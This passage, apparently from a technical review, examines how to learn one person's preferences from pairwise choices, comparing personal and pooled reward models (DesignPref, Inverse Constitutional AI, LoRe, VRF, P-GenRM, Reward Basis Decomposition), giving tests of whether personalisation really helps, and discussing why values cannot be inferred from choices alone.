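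A builder can also start from a network that already scores designs and adjust it to one person. *DesignPref*, the study of twenty professional designers, is the most informative test of this on generated screens. Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate screens from 100 descriptions and formed six pairs for each. Every designer judged all 600 pairs in a task planned to take 90 minutes, or nine seconds a pair, and marked one screen as "better" or "much better", with no option for a tie. Peng and colleagues told designers to choose the screen they would rather fix when both seemed equally flawed, so some picks reflect how easy a screen is to repair, as some did in *GUIDE*.

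The Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 reported earlier compares the designers' disagreement with what chance would produce. Since they picked the left and right screens about equally often, chance alone would make two designers disagree on 50% of pairs. They actually disagreed on 37.6%, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5, meaning that disagreement was only a quarter lower than chance would produce. Counting strength of preference as well lowers agreement from 62.4% to 38.6% and alpha to 0.10, partly because the designers used the scale so differently. One chose "much better" in 0.2% of pairs and another in 94%.

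Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on the 106 pairs that had split the group 11 to 9 or more evenly. GPT-5 sorted the 1,378 explanations into themes. Designers most often mentioned clean layout and readability, followed by prominent main buttons, a modern and polished look, colour and contrast, clear sections, and recognisable icons. Besides the opposite tastes in density, theme and decoration already described, they disagreed about buttons. Some wanted a single prominent one, while others wanted more modes and secondary actions in view. A model of one designer therefore has to learn which features she notices and what she prefers for each. The instructions asked for concrete visual reasons, so anything designers couldn't put into words is missing from these themes.

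The scoring network was UIClip, which had already been trained to tell web pages from versions with deliberately added flaws. It turns a screenshot and a description such as "well-designed settings page" into embeddings and uses their similarity as the score. For each designer, the researchers trained a copy of the network on 360 pairs, used 120 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the other 120. They adjusted only the last layer, because adjusting more of the network led it to overfit, or match the training pairs too closely to predict new ones well. No screen appeared in both training and test pairs.

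Training minimised a strength-aware margin loss:

max(0, *m* − (*s*_chosen − *s*_rejected))

Here *s* is a screen's score. The loss falls to zero once the chosen screen leads by the margin *m*, and the pair then no longer affects training. The margin for "much better" is 1.1 times the margin for "better". If *m* is 1 for "better", a lead of 1.05 gives zero loss for a pair labeled "better" but a small loss for one labeled "much better".

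The table shows held-out accuracy at predicting which screen each designer chose, averaged over the twenty designers. The language models received eight labelled examples, except in the last column, where they received none.

| Model | With the designer's own choices | With all twenty designers' choices | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned UIClip | 60.2% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5 | 58.9% | 57.6% | 57.7% |
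| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.5% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.8% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

The designer's own choices gave the best result in every row, even though the pooled UIClip had twenty times as much training data. But the gains were small. On 120 test pairs, the personal scorer got about three more right than the pooled one, and GPT-5 got one or two more right with the designer's examples than without them. All five rows use the same designers, so their results aren't independent.

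The personal scorer's advantage also depends on the strength labels. A personal version trained only on which screen won reached 57.2%, no better than the pooled scorer. It is odd that a 10% difference in margin would add three points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals to help rule out luck. The pooled scorer did better on the harder task of predicting both the winner and the strength of preference, with 41.2% against 34.4%.

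All these scorers also did worse than copying another designer chosen at random, which would predict a designer's choices correctly 62.4% of the time. If *q* is the share of designers who pick the left screen in a pair, this agreement rate implies that (2*q* − 1)² averages 0.248. The average gap between *q* and 1 − *q* must then lie between 0.248 and 0.498, so predicting the majority's choice on each pair would be right between 62% and 75% of the time. The pooled scorer's 57.5% is therefore low mainly because it misses much of what the designers have in common. A stronger scorer might make the gain from personal data larger or smaller, but we can't tell which from this study.

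Peng and colleagues add that designers sometimes changed their answers while deciding, which suggests that some choices were close to arbitrary. Nobody judged the same pair in two separate sessions, so we don't know how much this inconsistency limits accuracy.

In *Extracting Medicinal Chemistry Intuition via Preference Machine Learning*, Choung and colleagues (2023) collected more than 5,000 pairwise choices between molecules from 35 Novartis chemists over several months. They trained a single scoring model on all the choices, used it to prioritise compounds and steer a molecule generator, and released the data and code. Each chemist made only about 150 choices on average, so fitting a separate network to each would have been difficult. A pooled model makes sense if a company wants its chemists' collective judgement, but it averages away the view of a chemist who disagrees with colleagues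 for good reason. Two years later, *DesignPref* collected four times as many choices per person, enough to fit and compare individual models.

### Past choices in a language model's prompt

The GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen results in the table come from retrieval, which does not change the model's weights. The program stores the designer's past pairs with embeddings of the description and both screenshots. When a new pair arrives, it finds the eight most similar past pairs and adds them to the prompt with her answers. The prompt instructs the language model to infer her taste and to follow it where it conflicts with general design principles. For the pooled condition, the program finds the same pairs but averages the twenty designers' answers.

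Comparing examples that give average answers with examples that give the designer's own answers separates what a model learns about that designer from what it learns about screens in general. Gemini's accuracy was 53.7% with no examples, 56.2% with average answers and 56.5% with the designer's own. Comparing only personal examples with no examples would have wrongly credited almost all of the gain to personalisation.

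Retrieval works with very few choices, but retrieving by similarity can return the wrong ones. For a new login screen, the program will retrieve her choices among other login screens, although the best evidence of whether she likes dark backgrounds might come from a pricing page. The language model also has its own bias toward certain designs, which eight examples may not override.

### How a program infers written rules

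A written list of rules has the advantage that the designer can read it and cross things out. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, introduced a method that extracts such a list from pairwise choices between texts. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which people write principles and a language model judges outputs by them. The inverse method starts from the judgements and works back to the principles:

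1. A language model sees one pair and the person's choice, and proposes several rules that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair, with two different prompts to widen the range of rules.
2. The program computes an embedding of each rule and groups rules that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and records whether the rule favours the first output, favours the second, or doesn't apply. The program compares these votes with the person's choices.
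5. The program drops rules that don't help to reproduce the choices and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

A language model predicts a new choice from the final list and the two outputs. The testing and filtering matter most. When the researchers removed them, accuracy fell on all four datasets they tried.

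The rules can override a language model's default preferences if the model is capable enough. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing people's choices between chatbot answers, so that the "preferred" answer was the one most people had rejected. With rules inferred from 65 reversed choices, GPT-4o matched 66% of new reversed choices, compared with 27% without rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules.

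The evidence for individuals is much weaker. The researchers inferred three rules for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. One user had made nine choices and the other twelve. Each list of rules improved predictions of that user's choices and did not transfer well to the other's, but the researchers tested each list on the same choices they had inferred it from. A rule unrelated to a person's taste has a 7% chance of matching at least nine of twelve choices, so about seven in 100 such rules would do so by luck. Rules written to explain those choices are even more likely to match them. With 100 choices, an unrelated rule would almost never match 75 or more.

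Findeis and colleagues also warn that different lists may explain the same choices equally well, and that none of them shows why the person chose as they did. Our designer may read "prefer light backgrounds" and agree, when she was actually responding to the legible text that came with them.

### Two readers of the same rules

A list of rules doesn't determine a choice when the rules conflict. For example, "prefer light backgrounds" and "prefer sparse layouts" conflict when the designer compares a light, crowded screen with a dark, sparse one. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on pooled choices between chatbot answers. A language model that read the whole list made the same prediction as a simple majority vote of the rules only 73% of the time. Different language models often disagreed even about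 a single rule. When two models both treated a rule as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated runs of one model.

Their improved method, ICAI+, tries each candidate rule on a small sample, discards weak ones early, and has a language model rewrite borderline ones based on where they succeed and fail. This raised agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%. Clifford and colleagues suspect that when rules are vague, the language model fills the gaps with its own preferences, in which case part of its accuracy would not come from the rules. A builder can check for this by comparing the language model's predictions with a majority vote.

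Findeis and colleagues suggest learning a weight for each rule, which would turn the votes into named features. The weights would show the relative importance of light backgrounds and sparse layouts, which the language model would otherwise decide.

### Profiles written for one person

Several later methods model each person separately from the start. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) introduced one of these, SynthesizeMe, in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. It has a language model guess which of two answers a user preferred and explain why. It keeps the explanations that led to correct guesses, selects the set that best predicts held-out choices, and condenses that set into a profile. It then selects a few of the user's past choices to include with the profile in the prompt.

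Ryan and colleagues tested their method on 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of seven pairs of responses each. The largest model they used, Llama 3.3 70B, predicted 56.7% of choices with no personal information, 53.7% with the profile alone, and 62.0% with past choices, whether or not the profile was included. The margins of error are about four points, and there is no sign that the profile helped this model, though it did seem to help a smaller one. Accuracy with the full method rose by almost 0.8 points for each additional pair, up to the 15 they tried. A reward model they trained on thousands of other people's choices, with no personal information, reached 71.5%.

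They also compared profiles with what users in another dataset had written about their own preferences. A language model judged that a profile matched its own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's statement 46–47% of the time. Much of a typical profile would therefore suit almost anyone.

*PreferThinker* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. A model uses examples a person liked and disliked to describe their taste in five elements: art style, colour, medium, saturation and detail. It then scores two new images from 0 to 5 on each element and picks the one with the higher total. The scores are easy to inspect, but adding them up gives the elements equal weight, which would misrepresent someone who cares mostly about colour.

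Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, infer criteria from a person's writing and, in their strictest setting, keep only those that every sampled text satisfies. Some of these criteria can still be useless because generic text satisfies them too, so the researchers also train the system to produce criteria that distinguish the person's writing from good imitations. Criteria inferred from choices need the same precaution, since "has a clear title" may be true of every screen the designer chose and every screen she rejected. A person's writing is also only indirect evidence of what they would choose from a set of outputs.

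A correct list of a person's criteria would make their choices much easier to predict. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best models correctly predicted 70–75% of preferences, while a judge that received each person's true criteria predicted 98–99%. Some of that success is built in, because the benchmark treats those criteria as the ground truth for its preferences. Real choices also depend on things no list includes. Still, the result suggests that finding a person's criteria is harder for current models than applying them.

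### Ten, a hundred or five hundred choices

About ten choices are too few to need retrieval or to fit a network, so the builder should put all of them in the prompt of a capable language model that can view images. Results from Chatbot Arena support using examples this way for text. Evidence is lacking for screens, because the language models in *DesignPref* saw the eight most relevant of 360 choices, and someone with only ten can't be so selective. If the model also writes a profile, the designer should correct it before anyone relies on it.

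With about a hundred choices, a penalised weighted sum over five to ten named features or directions seems the best starting point. Rules also become worth testing, because far fewer of them will fit this many choices by chance. The builder can fit each model to 80 choices, predict the other 20, and repeat until every choice has been predicted once, keeping all the pairs from one request in the same group. This will reveal a useless model but won't show which of two good ones is better. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports that personalisation worked well from five examples and levelled off at around 100, but its model shares components across people, so a model fitted to one person alone may need more. No study seems to have compared all five forms on the same people with this many choices.

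With about 500 choices, fine-tuning the last layer of a scoring network becomes reasonable. The evidence is one study that used 360 training pairs per designer and didn't examine how accuracy changes with fewer. The study also didn't test a penalised linear score on the same network's embeddings, which takes less computation to fit and is easier to update, so the builder should try that first and fine-tune only if fine-tuning predicts held-out choices clearly better. At nine seconds each, 500 choices take 75 minutes, but a designer who makes two a day at work will need more than eight months. Her taste may have changed by then, so the builder should use her most recent choices as the test set.

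## Using other people's choices when one person has given few

Eight choices reveal little about our designer, but other designers may already have judged thousands of similar screens. A model can learn the many tastes people share, such as a liking for readable text, from those judgements. If people differ in only a few recurring ways, a handful of choices may also be enough to show which of those differences apply to a new person. There is good evidence that shared tastes help with a new person, but the evidence that a few choices can show how she differs is weaker than the published gains suggest.

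### What pooling loses

Suppose 14 of 20 designers always pick the sparser of two screens and the other six always pick the denser. A pooled Bradley–Terry model fits one utility per screen for the whole group. Since the designers picked the sparser screen 70% of the time, the model sets its utility 0.85 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3. It predicts the sparser screen for everyone, which is always right for 14 designers and always wrong for six. More choices from the same 20 designers would make the 0.85 estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the predictions for those six.

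When people split evenly between two outputs, a model fitted to their pooled choices gives both outputs the same score. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the two replies about equally, so it doesn't help predict which reply either user prefers.

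### Shared directions and personal weights

Instead of fitting each person separately, a builder can learn from everyone which properties people differ on, and learn from the new person only where she stands on them. The factorised reward does this:

*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *e*(*x*, *y*) · *V* · *w*ᵤ

Here *e*(*x*, *y*) is the embedding of request *x* together with output *y*. *V* is a table with one row for each number in the embedding and *K* columns, each a direction in the embedding space. Multiplying the embedding by *V* gives *K* scores, and *w*ᵤ lists person *u*'s weights on them. The Bradley–Terry model again turns differences in *r*ᵤ into choice probabilities. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers and *K* = 8, *V* has 32,768 entries learned from the whole group, and each new person adds eight weights.

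Suppose *V* has two columns, one that happens to score legibility and the other density. Ana's weights are (1, 2) and Ben's are (1, −2), so both like legible text, but Ana likes dense screens and Ben likes sparse ones.

| How screen A differs from screen B | Ana picks A | Ben picks A |
|---|---|---|
| More legible by 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| Denser by 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| Both | 82% | 38% |

If Ana and Ben judge the same pairs, a pooled model gives density a weight of zero. It still predicts their choices on pairs that differ in legibility, but does no better than chance on pairs that differ only in density.

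Suppose the people before our designer each had a density weight of either 2 or −2, equally often. If she picks the sparser screen from each of three different pairs whose screens differ by 0.5 in density, the probability that she is like Ben rises to 95%. In the earlier example, estimating a weight of this size precisely from one person's choices alone took 40 to 80 picks. Most of the reduction in picks comes from knowing what weights people tend to have, which *V* alone doesn't include. The reduction also depends on her resembling the people before her. If she is indifferent to density, there is a one in four chance that her three picks all go the same way, and the model will then assign a 95% probability to a strong taste she doesn't have.

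Either the weights must be able to take opposite signs or the columns must compensate. LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), a factorised method from 2025, requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so it can't represent Ben with the columns above. It could instead learn one column for Ana's whole taste and one for Ben's, so that Ana's weights are (1, 0), Ben's are (0, 1), and someone indifferent to density has (½, ½). It still couldn't represent someone twice as keen on density as Ana with these columns.

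Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. With a single column, LoRe's accuracy was 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Their method, which allows negative weights, reached 89.0%. With two columns, LoRe nearly matched it, at 88.8%.

The two sets of columns for Ana and Ben give the same predictions, so a builder shouldn't interpret any one column by itself. In general, mixing the columns of *V* and reversing the mixture in the weights leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the combined direction, *V* · *w*ᵤ, can be interpreted.

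### Ways to place a new person

LoRe and a similar method called PReF hold the shared part fixed and search for the weights that best fit the new person's choices. VPL (variational preference learning) replaces the search with an encoder, a network that reads the person's labelled pairs and produces a list of numbers describing that person, which the reward model takes as an extra input. In tests by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, VPL's encoder took 0.2 milliseconds per person, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that search. They warn that when people give little feedback, the encoder's output can become useless, which in effect leaves a pooled model.

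PAL describes each person as a mixture of prototypes, which are learned points that stand for typical tastes. It scores an output by how close the output is to the person's own point, so it can represent a preference for medium density.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, use prototypes differently. Their language model reads three of a person's past choices, describes the person's taste for the current request, turns that description into weighted criteria, and scores each answer by them. Training rewards the model for scoring the chosen answer higher and for covering criteria that the person stated or that another model inferred. The researchers then group the embeddings of these descriptions around 50 prototypes. To judge an answer for a new person, the program finds the nearest prototype and the most similar users in its group. The best version adds the average of 16 scores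 based on the person's own choices to the average of eight scores based on similar users' choices.

The similar users contribute less than this design suggests. On data from Chatbot Arena, the best version reached 75.9% accuracy, while 32 scores based only on the person's own choices gave 75.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Doubling the number of similar users to 16 lowered accuracy to 72.6%, slightly below the 72.7% from a single score without similar users. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging out the language model's inconsistency, though using similar users does save some computation.

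The methods so far mostly treat a person's weights as known once estimated, although an estimate from three choices is much less certain than one from thirty. Lee and Kweon's method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), keeps track of this uncertainty. Its encoder turns each of the person's pairs into an estimate with a variance, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with a smaller variance. VRF then compares the result with *K* shared types of taste, each also with a variance, and gives more weight to the closer types.

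When the types disagree about a pair, VRF makes a less confident prediction. If *μ* is the weighted average of the types' score differences and *σ*² is their weighted variance, the probability of the pick is the logistic function of

*μ* / √(1 + *πσ*²/8)

Suppose a person's weights are 0.75 on a type that puts A ahead by 2 and 0.25 on a type that puts B ahead by 2. The average is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of picking A. The variance is 3, so VRF lowers that chance to 66%. The correction never changes which output the model predicts, but it makes ambiguous pairs count for less in training.

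The formula for combining estimates is questionable because it adds their precisions, so two choices that point in opposite directions reduce the variance as much as two that agree. The conflict shows up only later, when the average falls midway between two types and the weights are spread over both.

A person may also have left evidence of her taste without making any choices. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) train a small ranker that takes as input the generator's embeddings of the request, a text profile of the user (past writing or a summary of past reviews) and each candidate answer. For each request in the training data, the generator writes 64 candidates, and the ranker learns to predict how much each overlaps in wording with what the user wrote. It needs no labelled pairs and has no parameters for individual users. To apply this method to screens,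 a builder would need finished designs by each designer and a good measure of how similar two screens are, which is harder to define than overlap between texts.

### The gains over a pooled model

The table shows held-out accuracy for methods that the two groups tested against a pooled model. Zhang and colleagues' results are for an eight-billion-parameter language model that gives each answer a single score. Lee and Kweon's results combine people in the training data with new people. PRISM and Chatbot Arena contain choices between chatbot answers, TL;DR contains choices between summaries, and PersonalLLM is artificial.

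| Data and research group | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | The group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (Zhang and colleagues) | 67.2% | 58.1% | 57.3% | not tested | 72.7% |
| PRISM (Zhang and colleagues) | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.7% | not tested | 65.3% |
| PRISM (Lee, Kweon and colleagues) | 60.1% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| TL;DR (Lee, Kweon and colleagues) | 60.9% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
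| PersonalLLM (Lee, Kweon and colleagues) | 90.4% | 86.6% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 95.3% |

The group's own method came first in every row. The older personal methods mostly did no better than the pooled model, and VPL always did worse than it. Zhang and colleagues trained their pooled model on unfiltered data, which may have given it an advantage. On PersonalLLM, PReF reached 94.4% for people in the training data but only 81.1% for new people, nine points below the pooled model.

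VRF also produced more realistic probabilities on PRISM, where the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. On the larger version of TL;DR, the gap was slightly wider with VRF. More realistic probabilities are useful even without a gain in accuracy, for instance in deciding when to ask the person another question.

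P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose steeply with the number of past choices:

| Preference pairs per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

These results don't show that three choices are enough to learn someone's taste. Zhang and colleagues trained the model separately for each row, so the rise may partly reflect better training. With one or two pairs, the model did worse than the pooled model, and the standard errors are around two points. The benchmark includes only 131 people, whom its creators selected because their choices seemed especially open to personalisation.

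### Borrowing from twenty judges of screens

Peng and colleagues' study of generated phone screens represents a new person as a weighted mixture of people who have already judged the same 600 pairs. The weights start out equal. After each answer, Bayes' rule raises the weight of everyone who would probably have given that answer. The program chooses each question to reveal as much as possible about which earlier people the new person resembles.

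To predict the new person's choice between two unseen screens, the program finds the 100 most similar pairs in the data. Each earlier person's label for a pair is 2 or −2 if they judged one screen much better and 1 or −1 if they judged it better, with the sign showing which screen they preferred. The program adds up these labels, weighted by the similarity of the pair and the weight of the person. Suppose one earlier person labelled a pair 2 and two others labelled it −1. With equal weights, the labels cancel out. If the new person's answers raise the first person's weight to one half and lower the others' to a quarter each, the sum is 0.5, which favours the first person's choice.

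This treats a label of 2 as twice the evidence of a label of 1 for every rater. But the raters used the scale very differently, so one who nearly always chose "much better" has almost twice the influence of one who hardly ever did. That difference is unrelated to which raters the new person resembles. Rescaling each person's labels first would be an easy improvement.

With eight answers from the new person, the mixture method reached 62.05% accuracy. The best alternative, which learns shared visual factors from the earlier people, reached 59.80%. A scoring network fine-tuned on the eight answers reached 59.03%, and GPT-5.2 with the same eight examples reached 56.78%. But the mixture method was almost as accurate before the new person had answered anything.

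The gain from the eight answers was less than one point, and Peng and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. They also acknowledge that their setting is unusual, because every earlier person judged the same pairs. In an ordinary log, each designer judges different screens, which makes it much harder to tell who resembles whom.

### Testing the personal part on its own

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues introduced, separates what a model has learned about everyone from what it has learned about one person. It writes each person's weights as

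*w*ᵤ = *w̄* + *δ*ᵤ

where *w̄* is the same for everyone and *δ*ᵤ is the person's departure from it. Separate penalties keep both parts small. Setting every *δ*ᵤ to zero leaves a pooled model, so any loss of accuracy measures what the personal terms were contributing.

They applied the method to two large collections of choices between chatbot answers. PRISM has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who talked with various language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers from 1 to 100. It also includes surveys of what participants say they want. Community Alignment has about 15,000 participants in five countries. The researchers used 200 of them who had each judged at least 50 pairs in English, with a median of 225 pairs per person.

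On Community Alignment, the fitted model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the general reward model it started from, which scored 64.0%. Removing every personal term changed accuracy by only 0.07 points, less than the variation between runs. The result was the same without the penalty on the personal terms and when looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

The researchers also held out 60 people and fitted only a personal term for each. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6% of these people's choices, compared with 63.8% for the general reward model, so other people's choices improved the predictions. Adding a personal term fitted to five of the person's own pairs lowered accuracy to 65.4%, and a term fitted to 50 pairs gave 66.1%, still below the shared direction alone.

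The researchers also run an *other-user comparison*, in which they score a person's held-out pairs once with the direction fitted to that person and once with a direction fitted to someone else chosen at random. Both directions include shared tastes, so only the personal part can explain a difference between the scores. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. Without this comparison, the three-point gain over the general reward model could easily have been mistaken for personalisation.

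Ma and colleagues ran a similar test with product and business reviews. They replaced each user's fitted parameters or examples with another user's. For every trained method, this changed the overlap between the selected text and the user's own text by at most 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that the generator had already used each person's profile to write the candidates, so a personal selector could add little.

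A null result could also mean that the method can't detect personal tastes. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with a mixture of likes and dislikes, who disagreed about many of the same answers. A single shared direction predicted 52% of these users' choices, while a user's own direction predicted 91%. A user's own direction was also more accurate than another user's, by an average of 40 percentage points.

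They then added an artificial preference to the PRISM data itself. For each pair of answers, they took the difference between the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, removed its component along one direction, and added a signal along that direction that was positive for half the users and negative for the rest. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with no more data per person than in the original dataset.

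However, the planted signal was strong. Even at the weakest level tested, it was half as long as a typical difference between two answers' embeddings. If such differences were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, their component along any one direction would be about 1/64 of their length, so the signal would be about thirty times as large as that component. The experiment shows that the method can find a taste that dominates people's choices, but not whether it can find one that affects only a few close decisions.

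### LoRe's training data and its published figures

In the same comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of held-out choices, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% and 67%. LoRe had memorised its training pairs, so its directions described those pairs rather than what people like in general. With a single column, LoRe could memorise little, and it came within half a point of the general reward model. The better results of Reward Basis Decomposition therefore seem to come from its penalties, not from a better account of how people differ.

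Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracy. Citing private correspondence with its developers, they attribute the discrepancy to a bug in the released preprocessing code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen answer from punctuation alone, in both the training and test data. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

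The bug casts doubt on LoRe's original figures but not on factorised rewards in general. It also doesn't seem to have affected the comparison by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, where LoRe scored 60.0% on PRISM.

### What could reconcile the results

Studies on both sides used PRISM, so the choice of dataset can't fully explain the disagreement, but they used different parts of it. Eldagla and colleagues kept all 1,029 people in its published training split. Zhang and colleagues used 720 people from a benchmark that was designed to find users whose choices suit personalisation and that dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings. A method could help those 720 people and still show no average gain across everyone. PersonalLLM goes further, with a setting that controls how much its artificial users differ, so success there shows only that a method can find personal tastes built into the data.

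Too little data per person might explain the null result on PRISM, but it is a poor explanation for the one on Community Alignment, where even people with more than 250 pairs saw no gain. P-GenRM also claims its gain from only three pairs.

How a model represents taste seems a more promising explanation. Reward Basis Decomposition gives each person one fixed direction in the embeddings of an existing reward model. If our designer likes dense dashboards and sparse login screens, her choices on the two kinds of screen partly cancel out, and density will have little weight in her direction. P-GenRM writes a new description for every request, so it could in principle capture both preferences. VRF retrains the network that produces the embeddings, which may then capture properties that a general reward model misses. In the *DesignPref* study, too, scoring networks fine-tuned for each designer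 beat a pooled one, though only by about three points.

Whether a gain reflects personalization also depends on the baseline. A gain over a general reward model includes whatever the new model learned about the group. A gain over a pooled model is better evidence, but the two models usually differ in other ways. On PRISM, VRF beat the pooled model by 1.7 points. When Lee, Kweon and colleagues replaced VRF's training formula with the standard one and kept the personal weights, its score fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model. Changing the training formula therefore made at least as much difference as the 1.7-point gain.

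P-GenRM provides the best evidence of a personal effect. Accuracy was 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on PRISM when the program used a person's own choices, but 66.9% and 57.7% when it used only the choices of eight similar users. But a person's own history may also be closer in topic to the current request. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the user asks for music recommendations, and the history includes choices between answers about music. Those choices might help predict anyone's response to the request. To rule this out, the researchers could have also tested the program with another person's choices on the same topic.

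The evidence so far suggests that most of the benefit of other people's choices comes from tastes that everyone in the group shares. Some of P-GenRM's gain may well come from individual taste, but nobody has yet separated that from the effect of topic. The null result covers only one kind of embedding and one simple form of taste, and Eldagla and colleagues do not claim that individual preferences are absent.

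### Checks before adding personal terms

The builder should start with a pooled model, and the people in the pool should resemble the new person and judge similar outputs. Shared tastes don't always transfer. The direction that Eldagla and colleagues learned from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, worse than the general reward model's 63.6%. The following checks then show whether personal terms are worth adding:

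1. Have at least a few people judge the same pairs, and look at where they disagree. If they rarely do, personal terms have little to learn.
2. Try to predict the choices from length, punctuation and file format alone. If this works well, fix the data before fitting anything else.
3. Compare the personal model with a pooled one that uses the same embeddings, training choices and penalties. Test both on requests that appear nowhere in the training data.
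4. Set the personal terms to zero, then replace them with another person's. If the model reads past choices directly, use another person's choices on the same topic.
5. Replace some of each person's choices with those of an imaginary lover of dense screens, or of sparse ones for half the group. Lower the share until the model no longer detects the difference, which shows how weak a taste it could miss.
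6. Repeat the comparison with the number of choices a new person will really provide.

The replacement test needs a lot of data. If the personal and pooled models make different predictions on a fifth of pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy over *n* pairs is about √(0.2/*n*). For a two-point gain to be twice its standard error, the test needs about 2,000 held-out pairs, such as 100 from each of twenty people. Even that may be too few, because one person's choices are not fully independent.

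Average accuracy can also understate a gain that matters. If people's tastes conflict on one pair in ten, and personal terms raise accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 80%, overall accuracy rises by only three points. Similarly, a pooled model can have good average accuracy while predicting poorly for the six designers who like dense screens. The builder should therefore report results separately for the pairs that divide people and for each person with enough data.

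If the personal terms fail these tests, the pooled model can rank our designer's screens for now. Her eight choices are still worth keeping, since the builder can repeat the tests as she makes more choices.

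## Recognising choices that do not show what the person values

More choices make a fitted model more precise, but they don't correct an error that most of the choices share. If our designer tends to pick whichever poster looks most finished, a model fitted to a thousand picks will estimate that tendency better than one fitted to eight, but it will still represent it as her taste. The builder needs information besides the picks to separate what she values from how she chooses.

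### One record of picks, several sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

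Suppose our designer nearly always picks the lighter of two posters. At least four explanations fit:

- She values light posters and occasionally slips.
- She values dark posters and nearly always picks the one she considers worse.
- She values neither and picks light posters out of habit.
- She never slips, so even her rare dark picks were exactly what she wanted.

All four explanations predict the same picks, so we can't find out which is true by collecting more picks. This is because, for any values and any behaviour, there is a planner that ignores the values and produces the behaviour. The second explanation has an exact counterpart in the softmax formula with a reliability *β*, where reversing the sign of *β* and of every weight leaves all the probabilities the same. Builders keep *β* positive because they assume that people tend to pick what they value, an assumption that no pick could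 contradict.

This is worse than being unable to determine the zero point and scale of utility, which leaves the ranking of outputs intact, because reversing the weights makes her worst poster the best. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that if a system knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

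Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual solution, does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running the planner on the reward function gives the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The habit explanation is about that short, because it consists of the behaviour plus a planner that ignores values. The explanation without slips is about as short. The reversed explanation is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

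The sensible explanation is probably longer than the habit explanation because it has to specify the size of every bias, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include that difference. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposites. The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

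Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) supports that hope in a simple setting, where someone makes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and has to trade one kind of mistake against another. An observer can recover the exact trade-off even if the person decides imperfectly, and this becomes easier when the decisions are more uncertain.

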